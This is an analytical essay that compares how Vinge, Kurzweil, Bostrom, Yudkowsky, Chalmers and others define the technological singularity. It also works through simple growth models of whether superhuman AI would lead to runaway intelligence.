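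In 2024, Kurzweil treated superhuman AI and the Singularity as separate events. He told readers that they were probably closer in time to the first superhuman AI than to his 2012 book, and closer to the Singularity than to his 1999 book. For someone reading in 2024, that puts superhuman AI before about 2036 and the Singularity before about 2049. He also expected superhuman AI to help engineers build the connections between brains and computers that would bring about the Singularity.

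Kurzweil expects that by the time AI becomes an extension of the human brain, in the 2030s, the machine part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Such a person would be superhuman by any ordinary standard, but Kurzweil reserves the term "Singularity" for a later, many-million-fold expansion.

Kurzweil's dates contradict The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, which describes the Singularity as the production of a superhuman intelligence beyond anything people can conceive. His claim that the acceleration is an old trend fits badly with The New Republic's *The Prophet*, which presents the Singularity as his later name for Good's intelligence explosion, although Vinge had used the word long before him.

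Kurzweil is not completely consistent about when the Singularity begins. In 2005 he divided the history of the universe into six epochs and wrote that the Singularity would *begin* with the fifth, the merger of human intelligence with technology. In 2024 he wrote that passing the Turing test, which he expects in 2029, would bring people to the fifth epoch. Together, these statements imply that the Singularity begins in 2029. He may think of it as a long period that begins around then and becomes overwhelming by 2045, but that is hard to reconcile with his remark that the early 2030s would not qualify as the Singularity.

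### Why 2045?

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 because he calculated that the intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He estimated that a thousand dollars would buy at least 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. With spending of a trillion dollars a year, the capacity added each year would rise from about 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living people combined, to about 10³⁵.

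AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and finds it unclear why this billionfold multiple should matter. If the world added as much thinking power each year in the early 2030s as the whole human race has, one would expect profound disruption by then. A billionfold increase makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the hardware built in one year with all existing human brains, although this probably makes little difference if machines last only a few years.

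The difficulty is general because an exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity doubles every year, each year adds as much as all earlier growth together. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, for example, the last step adds 8 to the 8 already reached. Kurzweil liked to tell the story of an inventor who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and twice as many on each square after that. In his telling, little happens on the first half of the board and the trouble comes on the second. But every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, and the middle is special only because the board has 64 squares.

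The same applies to what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", the place where growth seems to turn upwards. Its position depends on how someone draws the graph. Anyone who plots an exponential up to the present will see it bend upwards shortly before the right-hand edge. If the quantity doubles every year, extending the vertical axis to cover a range a thousand times larger moves the knee about ten years later, and the curve looks flat where the old knee was. Kurzweil's own descriptions have shifted in this way. In 2005 he wrote that progress was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that the sharply steepening part of the curve had begun in the early 2020s.

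Double exponential growth does little to set 2045 apart from other years. By Kurzweil's fitted formula, computing power per dollar doubled about every four years in 1900 and every fourteen months in 2000, and it would double about every eight months in 2045. It would double slightly faster in 2046, with no break between the two years.

An exponential can still reach a level that matters for some other reason. Kurzweil tells another story, about a man who goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than one per cent of his lake and returns seven doublings later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. The day the lilies cover the lake is special because of the size of the lake. To defend 2045, Kurzweil would need a similar limit, and he gives no reason to think that a billion times human intelligence is one. If he had chosen a million times instead, the growth he assumed would have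 made the date about four to seven years earlier.

The date also depends heavily on the speed of growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ computations per second for a thousand dollars takes 30 doublings, or 20 if the figure is already 10²⁰ in the early 2030s, which Kurzweil thought more likely. Fitting these into about thirteen years requires a doubling every five to eight months. At one doubling a year, the level he predicted for the mid-2040s would arrive in the 2050s or 2060s. In 2024 Kurzweil gave the actual doubling time as about sixteen months, which would delay it to around 2060 at the earliest. He kept the date of 2045 but changed the test from a billion times all human intelligence, which is a billion times per person if shared equally, to a mind extended "many millions-fold".

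One of Kurzweil's charts does imply a singularity at a particular date, but taken literally that date is about 2005, not 2045. In *The Six Epochs* he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next milestone on the other. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line, which exponential growth would not produce. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later, about half the time to the present. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, and the Web followed fourteen years later, again about half. Halving the remaining time at every step is the pattern of 1/(T − t), where T is the date of the chart.

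A more likely explanation is that people list recent events in more detail than distant ones. To answer the charge that he picked events to suit himself, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, which showed the same pattern. This answers the charge but doesn't remove the bias, because everyone who compiled those lists was also looking back from roughly the present.

Kurzweil wrote in both 2001 and 2005 that growth rates would remain finite and that, strictly speaking, there would be no discontinuity. But he argued that growth would become so steep that unenhanced people would experience it as a break in history. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on the idea, takes the rate of progress to be the function that has the singularity in Kurzweil's account. If so, there is no singularity in the mathematical sense, because Kurzweil says the rate stays finite. In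 2024 he explained that he uses the term as a metaphor.

This reply is better than the argument from a billionfold increase because it suggests a threshold: change might at some point become too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil jokes about this in a dialogue at the end of the chapter, where he tells a character named Molly that she will know the Singularity is coming when she has a million emails in her inbox. But he did not calculate 2045 from any measurement of how much change people can follow, and the limit would differ from person to person.

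### Nordmann's objection to the curve

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, criticised this reasoning in the special issue of *IEEE Spectrum* to which Vinge also contributed. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he first doubted that technological progress had accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had, apart from computers and reproductive medicine.

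This is one person's comparison, made before most people had used a smartphone or talked to a language model. It also measures something different from Kurzweil's graphs. Computing power per dollar might double every year while daily life changes more slowly than it did in 1920. But Kurzweil's 2005 definition requires a deep impact on human life as well as a rapid pace, so he needs a reason to think that growth in computing power will produce that impact.

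Nordmann also objected that even if progress had accelerated, the line leading to the singularity would be only a "simple-minded extrapolation" of an existing pattern. Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. People in that industry expected it to run into physical limits, but believers in the singularity assumed that nanotechnology would keep it going. They then applied the same curve to biology and the study of the mind, where nobody had shown that it holds.

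Kurzweil predicted the end of Moore's law, so it would be unfair to say that he extrapolated it forever. The objection still applies to his assumption that a successor technology will always be ready in time. Four past transitions are some evidence for a fifth, but they don't show that one will happen whenever it is needed.

Nordmann's best example is the brain-computer interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute by thought alone, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the real limit, the great concentration needed to send each bit, and that removing it would require knowing much more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes. The merger that Kurzweil now calls the Singularity needs this technology. If the interface improves slowly, machines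 could become vastly superhuman by 2045 without producing a singularity as he defined it in 2024.

### How much people could understand

Vinge weakened his claim about incomprehensibility after 1983. Kurzweil came to emphasize incomprehensibility more, but he never went as far as Vinge had at first.

In 2001 Kurzweil disagreed with the view that nobody can see past the "event horizon" of the Singularity. He said he had found it difficult to look beyond that horizon in the 1980s, but after twenty years of thought he felt able to understand many aspects of what lay there. He wrote that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. He repeated this in 2005, calling the task difficult but not impossible.

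Kurzweil's examples are quite general. He predicted that most intelligence would be nonbiological, that people would spend most of their time in virtual reality, and that civilisation would remain human. All of this could be correctly predicted even if unenhanced people would understand almost nothing of the science or politics of the time. In the same chapter, he wrote that unaided human intelligence would be unable to follow machines' cycle of self-improvement. He likewise predicted in *The Futurist* that people would think and communicate "in ways we can scarcely even contemplate today". He seems to have believed that people can know the outline of the future but not its details.

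By 2024 Kurzweil was more cautious, writing that people "cannot say with confidence" what life will be like after the Singularity. He justified the metaphor by saying that people cannot comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence. This is close to Vinge's view, but Kurzweil added that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens. In the 2005 dialogue, a machine-based character from 2048 tells Molly that she will be able to grasp what he is doing if she really wants to, and she works out that this means becoming enhanced. Kurzweil therefore thinks the world will become incomprehensible mainly to people who do not enhance their minds.

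Kurzweil did not share Vinge's doubt that enhanced people would still be the same people. He wrote in 2005 that future machines would be human even if they were not biological, and that people would transcend biology without losing their humanity.

Kurzweil's Singularity requires superhuman intelligence, although his definitions of 2001 and 2005 do not mention it. He thought unenhanced people could not sustain the pace of progress, and people whose minds had expanded a millionfold would be superhuman. But he did not think superhuman intelligence was enough. Suppose a superhuman machine appears in 2032 and makes discoveries that people struggle to follow, but nobody merges with it and daily life changes slowly. Vinge could call the machine's arrival the Singularity, but by Kurzweil's account the Singularity would not yet have happened.

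| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The creation of superhuman intelligence, in machines, networks or enhanced people | Accelerating progress in information technology, leading to a merger of people and machines |
| Continuity | Old models fail; the transition is probably very fast but may be gradual | Growth is smooth and finite but looks like a rupture to unenhanced people |
| Comprehensibility | "Far beyond our understanding" in 1983; "qualitatively less understandable" progress in 1998 | Understandable in outline in 2001 and 2005, with less confidence in 2024; enhanced people adapt |
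| Date | Between 2005 and 2030 | 2045, after human-level AI in 2029 |
| Is superhuman intelligence necessary? | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Is it sufficient? | Yes, as a prediction about what it would cause | No, because it arrives years before the Singularity |

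## How critics split the concept into separate claims

Vinge used "the singularity" to cover several claims, as Kurzweil did after him. By 1998, some of Vinge's readers were trying to separate those claims. The best record of their attempts is the discussion in which Vinge gave his two-point summary.

### What thirteen readers made of Vinge

Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one topic for long. So he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept. Thirteen wrote commentaries, Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians' mailing list. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the thirteen.

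Most of the commentators already had a strong interest in the subject, so they were a poor sample of the public. They are better evidence of what people who knew Vinge's work took "singularity" to assert, and they disagreed about that. Hanson wanted to keep to Vinge's concept and complained that many people preferred to discuss their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, didn't see this as a problem. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted, he answered that nobody could debate Vinge's statements until someone turned them into a specific model.

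Bostrom began his commentary with the ambiguity itself. He wrote that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used "the singularity" for at least three distinct things:

- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing.

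Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence turned out to be true and Unpredictability false, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was partly wrong about it. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another.

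People who define the singularity differently can easily disagree about whether it has happened, even if they accept the same facts about the world. If each of Bostrom's three claims can be true or false independently of the others, there are eight possible combinations. Three people who each define the singularity by a different claim will agree only when all three claims are true or all three are false. They will disagree in the other six cases.

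In his reply, Vinge called Verticality just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, so it was not part of his definition. He did not say directly whether Unpredictability was, but his two-point summary was about how well people could *understand* progress, which Bostrom distinguished from predicting it. Bostrom thought that someone who knew what a superintelligence valued might predict much of what it would do without being able to grasp what life in the resulting world was like. Vinge could therefore consistently answer that there had been a singularity in Bostrom's test case.

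Hanson thought the important disagreement was about timing. In a post to the list, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might create superhuman AI, and a world we can hardly picture, if they kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AI within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Only the forecast of a quick transformation goes beyond the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

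### Would superhuman machines take over, and how fast?

The physicist Michael Nielsen also found three claims in Vinge, but they differed from Bostrom's. The Dominant AI Hypothesis was that within a few decades AIs would dominate every area of life in which human superiority had been important. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis was that people would be unable to predict what happened beyond that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis was that new technology would make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict was pointless.

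The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis has a misleading name, because it is about prediction. Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", although he remarked that people can understand something without being able to predict it. On the Defeatist Hypothesis, Vinge recalled saying, or having a fictional character say, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state and measure. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of goals that would remain out of reach, such as sending signals faster than light.

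Nielsen's most useful addition was to separate dominance from intelligence. A very intelligent being may be unwilling or unable to run other people's lives. His example was the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He also pointed out that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superhuman machines might likewise occupy a niche that people have never used. Nielsen called this Limited AI and thought large parts of human life would continue much as before.

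Vinge found the scenario plausible. He added that people might not recognise such a creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. So the prediction that the singularity will end human control of the world is a further claim about the machines' goals and what they will be able to do, and it does not follow from how intelligent they are.

Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropian movement, accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. People already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and scientists who study the mind have not produced anything smarter. He also doubted that superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and firms, and so would have to work mostly at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used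 computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared.

More's conclusion was "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He could predict superhuman intelligence and deny the singularity without contradicting himself because the two terms meant different things to him. He took "singularity" to require a near-vertical rise, whereas Vinge allowed for a gradual transition. If the Surge made progress harder for people to understand, Vinge could have called it a singularity. The two men disagreed about speed, but they also used the word differently.

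Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote that "runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". He added that the program that starts the runaway could be far less intelligent than a person. On this view, machines might begin improving themselves first, and superhuman intelligence would be a product of the Singularity, whereas Vinge considered it the cause.

Two commentators objected to the mathematical associations of the word "singularity". Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He meant that the real world always has glitches, power failures and people who resist. Peter McCluskey thought the idea was useful for getting people to stop assuming that progress is steady, but he thought they should expect an S-shaped curve rather than a sudden step. He suggested calling it "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

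Benford's objection applies to a quantity that goes to infinity, which Vinge never predicted. McCluskey's new name might have prevented that misunderstanding, but it would not have answered Bostrom, because people would still have had to ask whether predictable superhuman machines counted as a transcendence.

### Three schools and nine meanings

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) divided talk of the singularity into three schools. He attributed to each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

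Yudkowsky associated the Accelerating Change school with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Event Horizon is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone equally intelligent could know what such minds would do. Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter ones, and its strong claim is that this feedback surges to superintelligence like a nuclear chain reaction.

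The comparison with a chain reaction depends on the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible. If that number is above 1, the process keeps growing until it meets some limit, but if it is below 1, the process dies out. At 0.9, for example, one initial improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself. A machine could therefore be superhuman, and could even improve itself for a while, without causing an intelligence explosion.

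Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts Event Horizon, which holds that nobody can know what happens after that point. It also assumes that progress continues at its old pace, while the strong form of Intelligence Explosion implies that progress would be much faster. Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion conflict as well, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If nothing can be predicted after smarter-than-human minds appear, then nobody can predict that they will surge to superintelligence.

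If "the singularity" meant all three strong claims together, it could never happen, however intelligent machines became, because the claims conflict. Vinge mostly avoided this problem because he used the trend in hardware only to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. It is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who extends his curves well past the date when he expects machines to overtake people.

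Yudkowsky also required a school of thought to have premises and a conclusion. He rejected an old Extropian definition of the singularity as the moment when technology advances fastest, because nothing interesting follows from it. A definition that only renamed superhuman intelligence would fail the same test. Yet the Singularity Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used such a definition on its website: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence".

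Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes that sentence for one of the nine meanings he found in the literature. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been one of the commentators in 1998. His nine meanings differ in whether they involve superhuman minds at all:

| Meaning | What happens | Does it involve superhuman minds? |
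|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Not necessarily |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of newer technology | Not necessarily |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes, as the result |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Yes, by definition |
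| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Possibly |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Possibly |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains but ends in a crisis | Not necessarily |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Not necessarily |
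| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a definite date | Not necessarily |

Of the meanings in Sandberg's table, only the emergence of superintelligence makes "the singularity" another name for superhuman intelligence. Sandberg did not count how often writers use each meaning, so the table does not show how common this one is. He noted that hardly anyone finds infinite progress plausible, although some people dismiss the whole idea because they assume it requires something infinite. He also thought that writers often treat as one event things that are likely to happen at the same time but need not.

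Sandberg reduces the nine meanings of "singularity" to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an "intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence". He credits this grouping to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But Bostrom's meaning, "Superintelligence", was only the creation of a superhuman mind, with no intelligence explosion before or after it. Putting both in a single group makes it harder to ask whether one could occur without the other.

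### How far above human, and by what kind of growth?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers divided the path to a singularity into steps. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse (quoted in Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). Chalmers argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

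Someone can accept the step to AI+ and reject the step to AI++. Suppose a machine surpasses the best living scientist by as much as that scientist surpasses an average one, and no later machine does much better. The first machine would be superhuman by most people's standards but far below Chalmers's AI++.

A defender of the renaming could fairly answer that "superhuman intelligence" should mean AI++, since nobody has settled how far above people a superhuman mind must be. That would remove this counterexample. But AI++ is only a level of ability, and machines might reach it over three centuries of steady work, with no runaway and no sharp break in history.

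The philosopher David Thorstad uses a different kind of definition, which he takes from Amnon Eden and colleagues, the editors of a 2012 collection of essays on the singularity. They define a singularity hypothesis as a choice of some quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. For Thorstad, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, and the discontinuity is a state in which machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny. This makes Nielsen's dominance part of the definition again.

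Eden and colleagues leave the choice of quantity open, so a singularity hypothesis can be about the economy or computing power rather than intelligence. If the quantity is intelligence, its growth must still accelerate, and whether it does can depend on how growth is measured. Suppose machine intelligence doubles every two years. Its growth accelerates if measured in units per year but is constant if measured as a percentage. By the percentage measure, which Thorstad describes as the usual one, machines could become a thousand times more intelligent in twenty years without any acceleration. They would be vastly superhuman, but there would be no singularity in this sense.

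### Four possible cases

In 1998 the commentator Mitchell Porter suggested sorting scenarios by the assumptions that separate them. Each assumption would become one axis of a table, and each empty cell would be a scenario nobody had yet worked out. A table with superhuman intelligence on one axis and a singularity on the other has four cells, and the critics' examples fill all of them.

A filled cell shows only that someone can describe the case without contradiction, not that it will happen. Most of the examples come from short commentaries that contain arguments but very little measurement.

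| Case | Example | Definition that the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence and a singularity | Machines redesign themselves in a runaway and human civilisation ends | Hardly any, because almost every definition counts this case |
| Superhuman intelligence without a singularity | More's Surge; Nielsen's Limited AI; steady growth past the human level | Definitions by extreme speed, by dominance or by a runaway |
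| A singularity without superhuman intelligence | A society too complex to predict; a population that grows towards infinity | Definitions by unpredictability or by infinite growth |
| Neither | Bostrom's nanotechnology alone | Definitions by fast and deep technological change |

Damien Sullivan offered a much tamer example of superhuman intelligence together with a singularity than Yudkowsky's runaway. In a post that Finney and colleagues preserve, he argued that companies are already superintelligences because they produce things, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. He wrote that, as far as superhuman beings and achievements are concerned, "the Singularity happened already". Anyone who uses "singularity" to mean only the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and who counts groups as intelligent, should agree with him.

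Sandberg's "linear takeover" model is the simplest example of superhuman intelligence without a runaway. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly. Suppose that people range from 95 to 105 on some scale, and that machines start at 0 and gain 5 points a year. For nineteen years every machine is below every person. Over the next two years machines pass everybody, and then they keep gaining 5 points a year. People who notice differences mainly near their own level would see a sudden leap, although progress never sped up. Sandberg counts this as a kind of singularity because superintelligence emerges, but it doesn't meet Good's standard of explosive progress or Bostrom's Verticality.

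The examples of a singularity without superhuman intelligence are weaker. The commentator Alexander Chislenko treated the singularity as the point at which people can no longer predict how civilisation will develop, and said that for most of them "this Singularity point has already arrived". But a definition that loose would also fit much of earlier history.

The other example is a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews. In the model, a larger population includes more inventors, who improve technology, and better technology supports a larger population, so the population approaches infinity at a definite date. All the minds in the model are ordinary human ones. But real population growth stopped following such a curve in the 1970s, so this singularity exists only in the mathematics. Vinge would have rejected both examples because he counted something as the Singularity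 only if superhuman intelligence caused it.

Bostrom described a world with advanced nanotechnology but no superintelligence, which he did not think would amount to a singularity. He expected technology there to advance very fast by today's standards, but he thought people would still find it extremely hard to design complex machines and medical instruments. It would probably take several years before nanotechnology produced most goods. Vinge agreed that this would not be a singularity. By Kurzweil's 2001 definition, however, it would be one if nanotechnology changed human life quickly and deeply enough, even without superhuman intelligence.

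Bostrom also considered superintelligence without nanotechnology. In that case, he wrote, nobody could turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time, so there might still be a singularity. Bostrom separated the claims more clearly than anyone else in the discussion, but he did not expect either technology to exist alone for long, because he believed each would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the brain.

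## Mathematical models of whether superhuman intelligence leads to runaway growth

Examples such as More's Surge show that people can describe superhuman intelligence without runaway growth, but not what runaway growth would require. We can use a mathematical model to study those requirements by assuming that a superhuman machine exists and then changing one other assumption at a time.

### One equation, three futures

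Let I be the intelligence of the best machine, with I = 1 at human level, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = kIᵖ.

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant k is that speed at human-level intelligence, and p measures how strongly intelligence speeds its own improvement. If p is 0, a more intelligent machine improves no faster than a less intelligent one. If p is 1, doubling a machine's intelligence doubles the speed at which it improves. If p is 2, doubling its intelligence quadruples that speed.

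If k is 0.1 a year, a machine at human level initially gains a tenth of human intelligence a year, whatever the value of p.

| p | Formula for I after t years | Reaches 2 | Reaches 10 | Reaches 1,000 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/20)² | 8.3 years | 43 years | 612 years | Never |
| 1 | e^(t/10) | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years | Never |
| 2 | 10/(10 − t) | 5 years | 9 years | 9.99 years | Year 10 |

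If we count I = 2 as superhuman, all three futures reach superhuman intelligence within nine years, but only the one with p = 2 has a finite-time singularity. So superhuman intelligence implies runaway growth only under a further assumption about p.

When p = 1, every doubling of intelligence takes the same amount of time. When p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and intelligence becomes infinite after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. With p = 1.1 and k = 0.1, that happens in year 100.

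The time to the first doubling is weak evidence of whether p is above or below 1, since it is 7.2 years if p is 0.9 and 6.7 years if p is 1.1. People could record exactly when machines reached human level and twice that level, and still not know whether a runaway was coming.

These results depend on a stipulated scale of intelligence. No existing instrument can show that one mind is twice as intelligent as another, and the values of k and p here are invented. The choice of scale also affects how the growth looks. Suppose a person makes one error per page and a machine of intelligence I makes 1/I errors. When p is 2, the number of errors per page falls in a straight line from one to zero over ten years, so growth that is explosive when measured by I is steady when measured by errors. The equation can therefore show which assumptions each conclusion needs, but it can't forecast anything.

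### Yudkowsky's four years

*Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky announced in a mailing list message (*Sites*, 1996), contains a short derivation of a finite-time singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that artificial researchers running on the computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. These doublings lie on the growth curve with p = 2 and k = 0.25.

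The derivation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking, that only thinking takes time, and that speed has no physical limit. If each doubling needed one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the series would add up to eight years. If each needed twice as much, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two years.

A delay that faster thinking cannot shorten also prevents computer speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each doubling requires an extra six months to build a factory. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year and so on, but never less than six months. Computers would still become a thousand times faster in about nine years, but growth would approach an ordinary exponential, with speed doubling about every six months.

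The researchers in this derivation only become faster, which makes them weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, although Yudkowsky wanted the essay to "drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". In his 1998 commentary, Chislenko pointed out that engineers who could model a small insect's intelligence and then had a million times the memory and speed would get "a lot of very fast insects". Chalmers (2010) also distinguished a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity*. So even a finite-time singularity in computing speed would not by itself produce the strong superhumanity Vinge cared about.

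### Hanson's objection

In his 1998 commentary, Hanson questioned the assumption of constant difficulty. He thought some people were picturing an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If intelligence multiplies productivity, and the next 1% is always as hard as the last, the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. These assumptions give p = 2.

But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls, because teachers start with the most useful ideas. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. For decades, computers made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law. Hanson's explanation was that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

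Whether growth runs away depends on how much harder the tasks get. If doubling a machine's intelligence makes the next 1% twice as hard to find, the two effects cancel and p is 1. If it makes the next 1% nearly three times as hard, p is about 0.5. If it makes it only one and a half times as hard, growth still runs away. Hanson gave good reasons to expect rising difficulty, but he had no measurement of how fast it would rise for designing minds.

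Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in ability is different from a higher growth rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year. If smarter workers raise output to 120, growth may still continue at 3%. He allowed that a larger economy might grow faster, but that effect would have been at work for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect growth to accelerate more than it already was.

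Yudkowsky later debated recursion with Hanson, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* he compared it to compound interest. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest makes a one-time gain of the kind Hanson described. If he used the interest to buy more bonds at the same 5%, he would have about $16,300 after ten years. An AI that uses its improvements to make further improvements is reinvesting in the same way.

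This is a fair reply to the claim that a gain in ability raises output only once. But compound interest at a fixed rate produces only exponential growth. A finite-time singularity would require an interest rate that rose as the friend became richer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence as the central question and called it an open problem.

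### Chalmers's missing premise

Chalmers restated Good's argument as a chain in which each machine can design one more intelligent than itself. He concluded that if each machine does so, they will produce a series of increasingly intelligent machines.

Even if every machine designs a more intelligent one, intelligence may increase only a little in total. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than a person, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and the percentage improvement keeps halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 21% more intelligent than a person.

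Chalmers ruled this out with a further premise, the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings a "proportionate" gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He wrote that denying this premise was perhaps the most promising way to resist the conclusion, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator in a later symposium focused on it.

His own defence of the premise was brief. He thought a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger than 10%. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

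Thorstad objects that this is only one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it doesn't show whether returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. He also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. Both objections are convincing. Chalmers's premise may still be true, but the example is very weak evidence for it.

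Even if each machine is more intelligent than its predecessor, intelligence need not become infinite at a finite date. If each is 10% more intelligent and takes a year to build, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years. For growth to be faster than exponential, the percentage improvements must get larger or the time between them must get shorter.

In 2012, Chalmers defined the singularity as a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. This is Good's mechanism for an intelligence explosion, and the definition does not require any quantity to become infinite. Superhuman intelligence is the result, but the definition also requires that it arise rapidly and through this process.

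### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion makes much bolder assumptions than Chalmers's premise. In the model, the speed at which intelligence rises equals the effort that goes into improving a system (optimization power) divided by the system's resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). Suppose that effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance equals the inverse of intelligence, 1/I, growth is hyperbolic, as it is when p is 2. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's version intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and reaches a thousand times its original level just before the end of month 18, when the curve goes to infinity.

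In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) considered the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth then becomes linear. The same formula can therefore produce runaway growth or steady progress, depending on the assumption about recalcitrance.

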